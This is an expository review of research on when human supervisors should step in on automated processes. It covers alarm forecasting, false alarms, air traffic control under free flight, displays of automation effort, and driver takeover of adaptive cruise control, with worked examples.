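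The students also could not intervene. They watched a recording of a simulated fault and named its cause, so the experiment covers detection and diagnosis but not the decision to act or the action itself. Adhitya and colleagues suggest a follow-up in which people correct the fault and the researchers measure how long the plant stays in an abnormal state. A hasty wrong answer would lengthen that time, so this single measure would reflect both speed and accuracy. The simulated plant that Balaji and colleagues use would suit such a test, because people adjust its valves and have two minutes to correct a disturbance before the plant shuts down automatically.

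Whether 20 seconds matters depends on the process. If an operator has two minutes to act, 20 seconds is a sixth of that time. In the tank example, an operator who waits for the alarm finishes responding 90 seconds after the tank begins to overflow, so with 28 seconds' notice the tank would still overflow for about a minute. Preventing the overflow would require at least 90 seconds of warning, and more if the operator responded more slowly.

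### Calculating the time to an alarm

The method Yang and colleagues published in 2025 can give much longer notice. It uses the same formula as the tank example, so most of the work is in finding a useful rate and deciding when the result justifies a warning.

The software finds the rate by fitting a straight line to the latest readings. It extends the line as long as every reading stays close to it. When a reading falls too far from the line, the software ends that segment and starts a new one, so gradual changes produce longer segments than abrupt ones. If the slope is too small to distinguish from noise, the software treats the value as not rising and gives no warning.

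The software then uses records of normal operation to set a threshold for how short the remaining time must be before it issues a warning. Each significant upward segment in those records gives a remaining time, and a warning at any of them would have been false because no fault followed. The engineer chooses an acceptable rate of false warnings, such as 5%. Because a limited set of records gives only an estimate of the true rate, the software calculates a confidence interval for the rate at each possible threshold, then picks the threshold at which the top of the interval is closest to 5%. Using the top of the interval rather than the middle makes the threshold a little shorter, which reduces false warnings but makes warnings a little later.

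The software also checks whether the rise is unusual enough to be likely to continue. It calculates three proportions from past segments: the share that ended at a higher value than the present one (p₁), the share that rose faster (p₂) and the share that lasted longer (p₃). It combines them into a score called the mixture entropy:

H = ⅓ [h(p₁) + h(p₂) + h(p₃)], where h(p) = −p log₂ p

The software warns only if the score is low, below about 0.14 in one of the worked examples. A new rise that is higher and faster than 98% of past segments, but has lasted less time than 98% of them, scores 0.08, which is low enough for a warning. In one simulated test, a rise lasted only 37 readings and never reached the limit. The software would have given a false warning if it had used only the predicted time left before the limit, but the score prevented it.

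With this formula, however, an operator could see a warning appear, disappear and return while the value climbs steadily towards its limit. This is because the function h is small when a proportion is close to 0 or 1 and largest in between. If the rise just described continues until it is longer than half of past segments, its score goes up to 0.24 and the warning condition is no longer met until the rise becomes unusually long.

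Yang and colleagues tried the method on records from a coal-fired power plant. A machine in one of its coal mills, which grind fuel for the boiler, had an alarm set at 50°C. One morning the alarm sounded, and the mill shut down eight minutes later, reducing the plant's output by 25 megawatts. Operators could have avoided the loss by starting a spare mill, but that takes at least 15 minutes. On that morning's record, the method gave a warning 11 minutes and 45 seconds before the alarm. Operators would then have had almost 20 minutes before the shutdown, enough to start the spare mill if they decided to within about five minutes.

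The estimate was less accurate than the outcome suggests. The software warns when the calculated time falls to 568 seconds or less, but the alarm came 705 seconds after the warning, so the calculation was at least two minutes short. The formula underestimates the time left when a rise is slowing down, because it assumes that the current rate will last. Suppose a value has climbed 10 points in 4 minutes, rising in proportion to the square root of time as some of the pilots' dials did, and is 5 points below the limit. At its current rate it would reach the limit in 4 minutes, but it will take 5. The pilots made the same kind of error when judging by eye.

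The uncertainty in the method affects only whether the operator gets a warning. The method gives no range around the predicted time, so an operator who reads "9 minutes" cannot tell whether that means 8 to 10 or 5 to 20. The difference matters when the operator is deciding whether to start a spare mill at once or take another minute to look for the cause. Yang and colleagues also have not reported any test with people. Their simulated data and plant records can show how early a warning would have appeared, but not whether an operator would have believed it or acted on it.

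Over three months of normal operation, 26 of the 938 significant rises in mill temperature produced false warnings. That rate, 2.8%, is below the 5% target, but it still means about two false warnings a week for one variable. Yang and colleagues have applied the method to dozens of variables at the plant, and 50 variables that behaved like this one would produce about 100 false warnings a week. Real faults are much rarer. If the mill had one fault in those three months and the method caught it, 26 of the 27 warnings would have been false.

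## Why false alarms make supervisors wait

An operator who knows that 26 of 27 mill warnings are false has good reason not to start a spare mill after every one. But the habit of waiting will also delay the response to the one real fault, leaving less time to act. In the 1990s José Kerstholt, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, studied this kind of delay using a simulated athlete instead of a plant.

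### An athlete who may recover unaided

Kerstholt (1994), in *Decision making in a dynamic situation*, asked 30 students to look after a runner during a race. A graph on the screen always showed the runner's fitness, from 100 (best) to 0 (collapse). Sometimes fitness fell because the runner had a problem with temperature, circulation or metabolism, and the runner would collapse unless the student chose the right treatment (cooling, rest or a drink). At other times it fell although nothing was wrong, and the runner would recover without treatment. Kerstholt called this a false alarm, although no alarm sounded. Both kinds of decline looked the same at first.

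Before treating the runner, students could ask whether the runner was red, sick, tired or thirsty. The answers made some causes more likely than others but did not prove any of them. Students lost money for each question, wrong treatment and collapse, and the student with the most money left at the end won a bonus.

Kerstholt told the students the chance of a false alarm, which was 25% for one group, 50% for another and 75% for a third. Every student saw 30 declines at each of three speeds, which would take fitness from 100 to 0 in 25, 12.5 or 8.3 seconds.

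The higher the chance of a false alarm, the longer students waited before they asked a question or gave a treatment. They then took longer to choose a treatment after asking, and drew worse conclusions from the answers. More of the runners who really needed help collapsed:

| Chance of a false alarm | Real declines that ended in collapse | Approximate number per student |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 7 of 68 |
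| 50% | 17% | 8 of 45 |
| 75% | 31% | 7 of 23 |

The last column follows from the percentages and the 90 declines each student saw. Students in the 75% group faced a third as many real problems as those in the 25% group but lost about the same number of runners.

Kerstholt also varied the fitness level at which false alarms ended. For some students the runner always recovered at 50, and for others at a random level. This made no difference to when the students stepped in, so they were not simply waiting for the level at which they could tell whether an alarm was false.

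The graph showed how fast the runner was getting worse, but the students stepped in at about the same fitness level whether the decline was slow or fast, as if the graph had a fixed alarm limit. A student who waits until fitness reaches 50 has 12.5 seconds left in the slowest decline but only about 4 in the fastest, and in the fastest declines students took 4.5 seconds on average to get from a question to a treatment. Collapses rose from 10% of real declines at the slowest speed to 29% at the fastest.

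### When another minute is worth its cost

Some of this waiting may have been sensible. Suppose that an unneeded action costs 10, that each minute of delay in dealing with a real fault costs 4, and that one more minute of watching will settle whether the fault is real. If p is the chance of a false alarm, acting at once costs 10p on average and waiting costs 4(1 − p). Waiting is cheaper when

10p > 4(1 − p), which means p > 4/14, or about 29%.

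With these costs, two of Kerstholt's three groups would have been right to wait:

| Chance of a false alarm | Average cost of acting now | Average cost of waiting a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 1.0 |

The harm from a minute's delay can change during a single fault. In the tank example, delay does no harm until minute 13.5, the last useful moment to start, so any doubt justifies waiting until then. After that, every minute adds to the spill. If a minute of spilling counts as a loss of 200, waiting is better only when the chance of a false alarm is above 200/210, or 95%. Evidence that justified waiting at minute 6 may therefore be too weak at minute 14.

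A high rate of false alarms therefore does not by itself justify a delay. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), from Cranfield University, covers 315 alerts in West African airspace that warned air traffic controllers of a possible conflict between aircraft. Experts judged 313 of them false. Even so, a controller should respond at once if delay in a real conflict would do more than about 156 times as much harm as an unneeded response, as it might when the danger is a collision.

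For waiting to be worthwhile, it must also be able to expose false alarms. If another minute would expose only half of them, and the operator would act on the rest anyway, waiting helps only when more than 4/(4 + 5), or 44%, of alarms are false. An alarm light usually looks the same a minute later, unless the value has dropped back below its limit, so an operator with nothing else to look at learns little by waiting. A trend graph shows new readings during that minute. The rise in the tank was hard to tell from noise after 50 seconds but unmistakable after two minutes. A trend display can therefore make a short wait worthwhile where an alarm alone would not.

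This reasoning can justify the students' later start, but not everything else they did worse as false alarms became more common. They took longer to choose a treatment, which may have been another way of waiting, since the line could still turn upwards. But they also drew worse conclusions from answers they had already paid for, which gained them nothing. Kerstholt suspected that students who faced mostly false alarms became bored and put in less effort.

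### Asking questions when acting paid better

Students could also lose time by asking unnecessary questions. Kerstholt's (1994) *Learning effects on strategy selection in a dynamic task environment* describes another experiment with the same runner. The 40 students paid half a guilder for each question, 1 guilder for each treatment and 5 for each collapse, and earned 2.50 for each cure. Half of the declines were false alarms, which always ended at a fitness of 50.

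Kerstholt first had a computer play the game thousands of times. At all three speeds, trying the treatments one after another earned more than asking questions first. Waiting to start treatment until fitness fell to 50 earned more than starting at 75, because by then most of the runners who would recover unaided had begun to recover. The best policy was therefore to wait and then treat without diagnosis.

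Only about half of the students' responses began with a treatment. Of the 40 students, 14 never asked a question and 16 always asked first. Some had practised for 30 minutes with a running total of their money on the screen, and others for 15 minutes without it. The longer training made students faster and better at choosing questions, but no more likely to skip them. Students with the longer training finished with 97 guilders on average, compared with 84 for the others.

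In the earlier experiment, students had asked for information before acting in most declines, whatever the chance of a false alarm. Kerstholt (1995), in *Decision-making in a dynamic situation*, compared people's choices with a mathematical model of the task and again found that they mostly asked first when acting first would have been more profitable and less work. Kerstholt (1996), in *The effect of information costs on strategy selection in dynamic tasks*, found that people shifted towards acting first when information was expensive, but still asked too often when it was cheap.

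Plant operators still have good reason to diagnose before they act. Trial and error worked with the runner because a wrong treatment cost only a guilder, did no harm, and visibly failed within seconds. At Three Mile Island, the operators' wrong action uncovered the core, and the level they were watching did not reveal the mistake. A preference for diagnosing first loses people some money in Kerstholt's game but protects a plant against premature intervention.

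### Several faults on one ship

In *The effect of a priori probability and complexity on decision making* (1996), Kerstholt, Passenier and colleagues had people supervise four independent systems in a ship-control task. Any system could go wrong while they were busy with another. People generally stopped monitoring the other systems while they diagnosed a fault. They could have stabilised a second fault to give themselves more time, but they tended not to interrupt the diagnosis they had begun. The researchers call this "cognitive lockup".

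Kerstholt and Passenier then added false alarms. In the first of two experiments in *Fault management in supervisory control* (2000), 39 students on maritime courses diagnosed disturbances that could be real or false. The false alarms changed how often the students checked the ship's systems and made them take longer to solve problems. When several disturbances occurred together, the students tended to deal with them one by one, which the researchers call tunnel vision.

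If people work this way, a false alarm can delay the response to a real fault. In the tank example, an operator who responds as soon as the alarm sounds still lets the tank overflow for 1.5 minutes. If the operator has just begun a 4-minute diagnosis of a false alarm on another tank and finishes it first, the overflow lasts 5.5 minutes. A trend graph of both tanks could help the operator decide which to check first, but only if the operator interrupts the diagnosis to look at it.

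The second ship experiment tested two forms of computer support with 30 maritime students. The automatic version gave the correct action. The interactive version gave the same advice, but only after the student entered the values of the symptoms. Students took more wrong actions with the automatic version. Entering the values may have made them look at the evidence and understand why the advice was right. After the researchers removed the support, both groups performed equally well, but the interactive group worked through problems in a more structured way. For an operator facing a doubtful alarm, the extra step might take a few seconds but prevent a wrong action.

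### Alarms that people can check

Unlike Kerstholt's students, who could always see the graph, many people who receive alarms have nothing to compare them with. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) tested both situations in four experiments with 256 people, reported in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. Participants inspected containers of a chemical product in a simulated plant. For each container, an automatic system showed a green light or raised an alarm, and the participant had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass. Participants also had to calculate and order supplies of chemicals.

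The alarm system caught 80% of bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones throughout. The researchers changed only how many containers were bad, and this determined how far people could trust an alarm. The share of alarms that were true rose from 10% when about 1 container in 20 was bad to 90% when about 4 in 5 were. Alarms for a rare fault can therefore be mostly false even when the equipment is no worse than any other.

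In the first experiment, 56 students could not check whether an alarm was true. Of the 21 students for whom 70% or 90% of alarms were true, 16 responded to nearly all of them. Of the 35 for whom half or fewer were true, 16 ignored nearly all of them, 16 responded to only some, and three responded to nearly all.

Without other information, a person who responds to only some alarms can't pick out the true ones. If 30% of alarms are true, a person who ignores them all is right 70% of the time, while one who responds to a random 30% is right only 58% of the time. Ignoring them all was the best policy in this experiment because a missed fault and an unneeded response counted as equally bad. Where a missed fault does much more harm, as in a power plant, Manzey and colleagues recommend giving operators binding orders to respond to every alarm. Airline pilots already work under such orders for collision-avoidance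 warnings.

In the second experiment, 80 students could check an alarm by opening an image that always showed the container's true condition, though this took about eight seconds and interrupted their other work. The students now checked most alarms, even when 90% were false, and no student who received mostly false alarms ignored nearly all of them. They made the right decision on 98% of alarms when only 10% were true, but on 87% when 90% were true, because they often acted on the more reliable alarms without checking.

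Checking so often reduced the amount of other work students completed. Where half or fewer of the alarms were true, they completed about 61 supply orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. In a third experiment, the researchers nearly doubled the time a check took, to about 14 seconds, but people checked only slightly less. Giving people an additional task had more effect. In the fourth experiment, people had two other jobs to do, and three of the 12 whose alarms were 90% false ignored nearly all of them, although they could have checked.

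These results suggest that operators who can check an alarm against a trend graph will be less likely to dismiss a real alarm as false. But the image in the experiment was always right, whereas a trend graph can mislead, as it would have at Three Mile Island. Checking also takes time. An eight-second check hardly matters when a tank is filling slowly, but it would have taken up nearly all of the fastest decline in Kerstholt's experiment. For a driver, a false signal may last less than a second, which is too short to check.

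These four experiments show more about whether people responded to alarms than about how soon. Manzey and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Getty and colleagues measured response times. People responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, and clearly more slowly when only 25% were. If delay grows gradually with false alarms in one task but sets in suddenly in another, designers cannot assume that a small increase in false alarms will cause only a small delay.

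Alarm systems can also miss faults. In *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014) studied such alarms with 65 engineering students, who watched engine gauges while doing two other tasks. One group had no alarm, and the others had alarms that caught between 69% and 94% of faults, depending on the group. Every group with an alarm handled the gauges better than the group without one. But students with the least reliable alarm had to put more effort into watching the gauges themselves, and did relatively worse on another task.

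The same article describes an analysis of 22 earlier studies, which found that people helped by automation less than about 70% reliable did worse than people with no help. The students whose alarm caught 69% of faults still gained from it, so 70% is a rough guide. When an alarm misses faults, people have to spend time watching a display of the process itself.

### Alarms graded by likelihood

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, so the operator can't tell from it whether a case is borderline or almost certain. A likelihood alarm has several grades, such as "possible fault" and "probable fault". These let the operator respond immediately to some alarms and delay responding to others.

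The earlier costs show how much this could save. Suppose that 50 of 100 alarms are false, and that the operator could tell whether any alarm is real by watching for a minute. If the system gives only one kind of alarm, the operator should always wait, and responding late to the 50 real faults costs 200. Now suppose the system labels 40 alarms "probable", of which 4 are false, and 60 "possible", of which 46 are false. The operator acts immediately on the probable ones, and the four unneeded actions cost 40. The operator waits on the possible ones, and responding late to the 14 real faults among them costs 56. The total is 96, less than half as much as before.

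This depends on the grades being accurate and on operators still following up lower-grade alarms, which include 14 real faults. Manzey and colleagues recommend graded alarms when people cannot check an alarm. They cite a study by Wiczorek and Manzey in which such alarms significantly improved decisions when people had no other source of information. An operator with a trend graph can already estimate how likely a fault is, so the grades would probably add less. They might still help the operator decide which of several graphs to open first.

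### Muting alarms that the operator saw coming

A true alarm can also be a nuisance if the operator has already noticed the problem and is dealing with it. Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2025), in *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms*, tried to mute such alarms automatically. They had 24 engineering students watch one-minute videos of a simulated plant, which showed a trend line of each reading's last 15 seconds. The students had to click on any reading they expected to set off an alarm within four seconds. They also had to keep the water in a tank between two levels on a second screen.

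A camera tracked where the students looked. The system muted an alarm if the student had looked at the reading that triggered it at least twice between four seconds and one second before the alarm, and the reading also met a second condition. In one version the reading had to be close to its limit, in another it had to have fluctuated a lot, and in a third a curve fitted to its recent values had to predict that it would cross the limit. A normal alarm lit up the reading in yellow and played a chime, while a muted one only outlined the reading in yellow.

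The students preferred all three versions to ordinary alarms, but did not control the tank significantly better with any of them. The researchers suggest that the tank took up so much of the students' attention that they seldom looked at the other readings enough to trigger the muting, so in most trials the alarm sounded as usual.

The odds that a student had correctly predicted an alarm were nearly four times as high when the system muted it as when it did not, so looking was a useful clue to whether a student had anticipated an alarm. But it was far from reliable, because students often failed to predict muted alarms. The system most often muted alarms for fluctuating readings, which attracted many looks, but students were no better at predicting those alarms.

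Muting is risky because a person can look at a reading without understanding it. On the Deepwater Horizon, the mudlogger reviewed the pressure log and noticed no problem. A system that treated his review as a sign that he expected trouble could have muted a warning he needed. Herdt and colleagues propose an upper limit on the number of looks, since someone who keeps returning to a reading may be confused by it. This limit would not identify someone who glances at the reading twice and wrongly concludes that all is well.

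Eye tracking of this kind makes sense only alongside a trend display or something similar, because an operator who sees nothing until the alarm sounds cannot anticipate it. It also does not solve the problem of false alarms. Every video contained one alarm, and the students never had to decide whether it was true. An operator who has watched a reading rise and fall harmlessly all morning might welcome having its alarm muted, but would then be slower to notice when the reading did not fall.

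## Air traffic controllers supervising self-routing aircraft

In the 1990s, most aircraft followed fixed airways, and controllers directed them so that they stayed apart. Aviation planners hoped to fit more aircraft into the sky by letting crews choose their own course, speed and altitude. Under the American version of the plan, "free flight", crews would take over much of the work of keeping a safe distance, using satellite navigation and electronic alert zones around each aircraft. Controllers would step in only when crews could not resolve a conflict themselves or the airspace became too busy.

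This way of working, called management by exception, began in factories and offices. In 1911 the engineer Frederick Taylor advised managers to have an assistant review reports and point out only the unusually good and bad results. Designers of automated systems later gave the assistant's job to a computer. The plan would have made reactive monitoring the official method for controllers.

Dekker and Woods argue in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999) that designers had confused two things a supervisor might react to. An anomaly is process behaviour that departs from what is normal or expected, such as two aircraft converging. An exception is a judgement that whoever is in charge is not handling the situation well, or soon won't be. If the crews of two converging aircraft have noticed each other and one is about to turn, there is an anomaly but no exception, so the controller can leave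 them alone.

A trend graph of the distance between the two aircraft would show the anomaly, and a forecast would show when they would come too close, but neither would show whether the crews had a plan.

### One silent aircraft in crossing traffic

Dekker and Woods could not observe anyone doing the new job, because no air traffic system worked that way yet. They invented incidents that might happen under the proposed rules and asked practitioners to solve them. They gave the incident they report in most detail to four working controllers (with an average of nearly 14 years' experience), an airline pilot and a flight dispatcher, who plans and follows flights for an airline. The participants prepared with mocked-up pages from future handbooks.

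All six participants sat in front of a still picture of a radar screen showing two crossing streams of traffic. Just after reporting the start of a climb, one aircraft had begun transmitting the code for a radio failure and stopped reporting its altitude. The participants discussed what to do and drew aircraft movements on the picture, with no time limit. The researchers filmed and transcribed the discussion and used it as their data.

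The participants first tried to work out where the silent aircraft would go. Its last reported altitude was 33,000 feet, but it could by then have been at 37,000. One controller expected it to land at the nearest suitable airport, and another thought it would continue to its destination and circle there until its scheduled arrival. A procedure for radio failures existed, but the participants did not trust the crew to follow it. They then considered four interventions:

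| Suggestion | Authority taken back | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Direct all incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart | Full, over all of them | A "mad scramble" for the controller, with perhaps twice the spacing needed |
| Have every aircraft announce each manoeuvre first | A little, from all of them | Too many messages for a controller busy with an urgent problem |
| Direct only the aircraft at the front of the stream | Full, over a few | Nobody knew what those behind would do, and the controller might steer aircraft together |
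| Warn incoming aircraft about the silent one | None | Nobody could tell them where it was going |

One controller then asked whether they had to do anything, since they lacked so much information. Another suggested that the incoming crews would see the silent aircraft better on their own collision-avoidance displays. That was optimistic, because the failure might have affected the equipment those displays relied on.

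This is evidence of how controllers reason, but only weak evidence of how they would behave. It comes from one group discussing an incident that the researchers deliberately made ambiguous. Rejecting an option had no consequences for the group, whereas a controller on duty would have had to choose something while the aircraft kept moving. The researchers did not compare displays or measure when anyone would have intervened. But the discussion brought out practical objections to each intervention that response times alone would not have revealed.

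### Early and broad, or late and deep

The controllers disagreed on when to intervene, how many aircraft to include and how much authority to take back from them. Theorists of supervisory control had already ranked ten levels of authority, from fully manual to fully automatic, but the ranking does not specify when a supervisor should move from one level to another.

The timing of an intervention affects how many aircraft the controller must direct and in how much detail. At first, nobody knows which aircraft the problem will affect, so an early intervention has to be broad. It slows traffic, gives the controller a lot of work and restricts pilots who see no reason for it. A controller who waits can see more clearly which aircraft are in danger, but the situation may by then require detailed control, and there is time to instruct only a few. The others go on choosing their own routes in the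 same airspace, a mixture the controllers wanted to avoid. Dekker and Woods found similar links between these choices in their other incidents, which included turbulence, thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure.

The researchers call this a double bind because an early intervention is hard to justify and a late one has little time to work. They also contend that neither training nor experience can remove the dilemma. Their study can't support that claim, because the participants were new to the rules and nobody retested them after practice.

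Waiting for evidence does not always lead to a double bind. The tank operator had more than eight minutes in which an intervention was neither premature nor late. Whether a controller faces a double bind depends on whether the number of aircraft that might be involved falls faster than the number the controller still has time to instruct. Suppose a conflict is 8 minutes away, each instruction takes 20 seconds and an aircraft needs 2 minutes to move clear. The controller must finish giving instructions by minute 6, and can instruct three aircraft a minute until then. The last two columns show how many aircraft might be involved if evidence arrives slowly or quickly.

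| Minute | Aircraft there is time to instruct | Possibly involved, slow evidence | Possibly involved, fast evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

If evidence arrives slowly, the controller is in a double bind at every point in the table. If it arrives quickly, then from minute 2 onwards the controller can reach every aircraft that might need to move. These numbers are invented, and the study provides no real ones that would show which column is more realistic.

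One controller in the study suggested calling the airline, whose dispatchers might be receiving engine power settings and could work out from them whether the silent aircraft was climbing. The others thought this would take a lot of coordination. If the data link still worked, showing the same information on the radar screen could have ruled out many aircraft sooner, without a call.

A simpler instruction would also help. In another incident, controllers suggested telling aircraft in general where not to go, which they considered easier than telling each one where to go. In the example, a single message closing a block of airspace might take 20 seconds, no matter how many aircraft heard it. Early, broad intervention would then take little of the controller's time, although it would still cause the airlines some delay.

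### Steelworkers who let faults grow

Supervisors in a steelworks had faced a similar problem two decades earlier. A 1976 report for the European Coal and Steel Community examined an automated mill that rolled hot steel into strip at Hoogovens in IJmuiden, the Netherlands. According to Dekker and Woods, the supervisors could see little of what the automation was doing and often could not tell what had caused a malfunction. They were also unsure how their actions would combine with corrections the automation was already making, so they frequently let faults get worse.

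Suppose the strip is coming out too thick, and the computer is already narrowing the gap between the rollers. If the supervisor narrows it as well, the strip may become too thin. But if the supervisor wrongly assumes that the computer is correcting the fault, nobody corrects it. The supervisor needs to know what the computer is doing about the fault, so a graph of the strip's thickness would not be enough. At Hoogovens, supervisors could be sure that something was wrong and still not know whether to act. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon, by contrast, waited because they believed that the well was sealed.

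*Cognitive Technologies*, Woods's 1985 article on computer advisers, cites the Hoogovens report for a related conflict between responsibility and authority. A supervisor may be responsible for the result but have no practical choice except to accept what the machine does or override it completely. If a mistaken override has serious enough consequences, the supervisor may stop overriding the machine at all. Woods also cites the report on how hard it is to stay skilled enough to take over from automation that seldom needs help. The case explains why supervisors delayed, but neither account gives the number of faults or how long supervisors waited.

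### Showing how hard the automation is working

Software can detect conflicts and alert the controller, but Dekker and Woods argue that this only moves the decision about when to intervene to the software. Somebody still has to choose the distance or traffic density that triggers the alert. An early alert doesn't take account of what the controller knows about the flights, while a late one means the controller takes over when the situation is already deteriorating.

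They add that designers typically set such limits too early or too late. This criticism of alarms is too harsh, because any limit will be early for some faults and late for others and may still prevent accidents. They object more convincingly that the automation handles everything until the alert and the controller handles everything afterwards, so the two never work on the problem together.

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes the same sudden handover in aircraft. Ice or engine trouble can make one wing produce less lift than the other. The autopilot compensates, and the crew may notice nothing until the autopilot can barely correct any further. They then take over late, unprepared for an aircraft that is hard to control. A human pilot at the controls would probably have mentioned the extra effort much earlier.

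Both works propose a display that shows this effort before the automation reaches its limit. Woods and Sarter want it to show when the automation is having trouble, taking extreme action, or competing with someone or something else for control of the same part of the aircraft. The supervisor could then ask about the difficulty, investigate it or make a small correction before a full takeover became necessary.

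This differs from a trend display of the process. Suppose the tank has an automatic outlet valve that holds the level at 50%. The inflow begins to increase, and the valve, which was half open, opens by a further 2.5 percentage points a minute to compensate. For 20 minutes the graph of the level is flat, a rate-of-change cue shows zero, and a forecast based on the level predicts no overflow. Then the valve is fully open and the level starts to rise. A display of the valve's position would have shown the trouble from the start. With the valve 90% open, the formula for the time to a limit gives

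(100 − 90) / 2.5 = 4 minutes

until the automation can do no more. The operator can use those minutes to reduce the inflow, while the level is still normal.

A display of effort can also show too much. Woods and Sarter give the example of a sound that plays whenever the automation adjusts an aircraft's trim, the setting that keeps it balanced in flight. Most of those adjustments are routine, and the sound would distract crews in a difficult moment. Designers therefore have to define what counts as extreme effort in each situation, so they still face part of the problem of setting a limit. Woods and Sarter suggest increasing the feedback in stages, and leave the details to be worked out through prototypes and trials with crews. Researchers have since tested continuous feedback on drivers in simulators.

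In air traffic control, the display would have to show how well crews and their equipment were keeping aircraft apart, perhaps by counting how often crews had to change course. Such a display might not have helped much with the silent aircraft, because the participants' main difficulty was that they didn't know where it was going, and a measure of the other crews' effort would not have shown them.

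### Software that steps in on the controller

Controllers still keep aircraft apart themselves, but in some later research, software monitors the controller instead. IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, had 18 students and staff at Delft University of Technology direct simulated traffic and keep aircraft five nautical miles apart. The software counted decisions that created new conflicts. In different 15-minute runs, it stepped in after one, two or three of these decisions, or not at all.

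Once triggered, the software spent 30 seconds suggesting new headings for aircraft in conflict. It carried out each suggestion unless the participant rejected it within 15 seconds. The researchers left out two participants who performed much worse than the rest.

Participants had the fewest conflict alerts when the software intervened after the first such decision. They also created fewer conflicts themselves than when it intervened after three decisions or not at all. But their overall workload ratings did not improve. Their frustration ratings were higher when the software intervened earlier, though not significantly, and many complained that it interfered with their plans.

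Participants often deliberately put two aircraft on conflicting courses to solve an urgent problem, intending to turn one of them again later. The software counted this as a bad decision because it had no information about their intention. In Dekker and Woods's terms, it correctly detected an anomaly but misclassified it as an exception. A supervising controller could easily make the same mistake about a crew that was about to turn.

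The experiment does not show that human controllers should intervene earlier, because software can calculate new headings almost instantly and so avoids much of the work that makes early intervention difficult for a person. The participants were also not professional controllers, and they could change only headings, in traffic that ran at twice normal speed. IJtsma and colleagues conclude that automation may work better if it helps controllers combine information and leaves the decisions to them.

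### Finding out whether an intervention was needed

When an early intervention prevents a conflict, it also removes the evidence that it was needed. If a controller moves two streams of traffic apart and no conflict occurs, the outcome looks the same whether or not one was coming. Suppose that 30 of 100 early interventions prevent a real conflict. All 100 end without incident, but each causes a delay that airlines can complain about, and no one, including the controller, can tell from the outcomes which 70 were unnecessary.

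Dekker and Woods think this could keep controllers from learning when to step in. Controllers would intervene earlier after a close call, but if no others followed, the early interventions would start to look excessive. They would then drift back to intervening later until the next close call. Dekker and Woods base this prediction on conversations with practitioners and did not track interventions over time.

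Supervisors of other equipment can sometimes easily find out whether an intervention is needed. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a plant operator who receives an automatic warning that a pump needs replacing. The operator gets a spare ready but lets the old pump run to see whether the prediction is right. A controller cannot safely do this with two converging aircraft. A simulator could replay the recorded traffic without the controller's intervention, but only by assuming what the crews would have done.

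Herrmann mainly proposes controls for AI systems that let people change what the automation does for a limited time without shutting it down. Lorry drivers, for example, sometimes switch off their automatic emergency brakes where cars join a motorway close in front of them, then forget to switch them on again. A button could suspend the system briefly and then restore it automatically. Herrmann also wants the controls to show clearly who is in charge, let users undo an intervention, and record each one with the reason for it. If people keep making the same intervention, someone should change the system permanently.

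Controls like these could make early intervention easier to justify, because an unneeded action usually does less harm when someone can quickly undo it. In the earlier example of false alarms, waiting a minute was better when more than 29% of alarms were false. If the penalty for an unneeded action were 2 instead of 10, that threshold would rise to 4/(2 + 4), or 67%, so the operator could act at once on much weaker evidence.

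The proposal gives more guidance on how to intervene than on when. Herrmann does not want people to have to monitor an AI system in detail, so they would still depend on a signal that the system needed attention. Herrmann offers no experiment. Complete interfaces of this kind do not yet exist, and the situations they are meant for are too rare and unpredictable to reproduce easily in a laboratory.

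## Drivers supervising cruise control and lane keeping in simulators

Drivers usually have much less time to intervene than air traffic controllers or plant operators. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres a second (67 mph) under adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the speed to stay 1.5 seconds, or 45 metres, behind the car ahead. The car ahead brakes to a stop at 0.5 g, or half the acceleration of gravity. The cruise control brakes too, but at no more than 0.28 g. If the driver does nothing, the cars collide after about 6.5 seconds. A driver who can brake at 0.8 g has to start within about 5.4 seconds to avoid the collision.

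Many cars warn the driver to resume control when the automation reaches a limit or is about to. This warning, called a takeover request, usually combines a sound and a symbol. If the request came 4 seconds after the car ahead began to brake, the driver in the example would have 1.4 seconds to look up, understand the problem and press the pedal.

Continuous feedback is an in-vehicle display that constantly shows how close the automation is to its limits, much like the display of effort that Woods and Sarter wanted for pilots. In the example, it could show within the first second or so that the cruise control was braking as hard as it could. But drivers have to take their eyes off the road to read the display, so some designers prefer to show nothing until the driver needs to intervene.

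### A shape that shows the gap closing

Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, designed a continuous display for a cruise control with the same 0.28 g limit, which they modelled on a 2004 Mercedes system. A yellow shape on a 7-inch dashboard screen changed with the traffic:

| Feature | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Position on the screen | The time gap to the car ahead (lower meant closer) |
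| Height of the shape | How soon the cars would collide at their current speeds (taller meant sooner) |
| Width of the shape | The difference between their speeds |
| Triangle | The driver's car was catching up or matching the other's speed |
| Trapezoid | The car ahead was pulling away |
| Dashed lines | The limits of the cruise control's braking |
| Fading colour | Rain was weakening the radar signal |

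The estimated time to a collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, the same calculation as for the tank's time to overflow. The estimate is too long when the car ahead is braking hard, because the closing speed keeps rising. Two seconds into the example, the gap is 40.7 metres and the closing speed is 4.3 metres a second, which gives 9.4 seconds, but the cars would collide in 4.5 seconds. The shape would still be growing quickly, so a driver could see the situation getting worse without relying on the estimate.

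Twenty-four drivers used a simulator, some with the display and some without. Each made two 20-minute drives in which they could switch the cruise control on or off, and two without cruise control. In heavy traffic, the car ahead sometimes braked too hard for the cruise control to keep its distance. In rain, the radar sometimes stopped detecting the car ahead, and the cruise control accelerated towards 55 mph. A driver who left the cruise control on would experience 44 failures per drive, most of them mild.

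In traffic, drivers who had the display braked in response to failures more often and sooner than those without it, and they were about as quick whether the failure was mild or severe. All five collisions involved drivers without the display.

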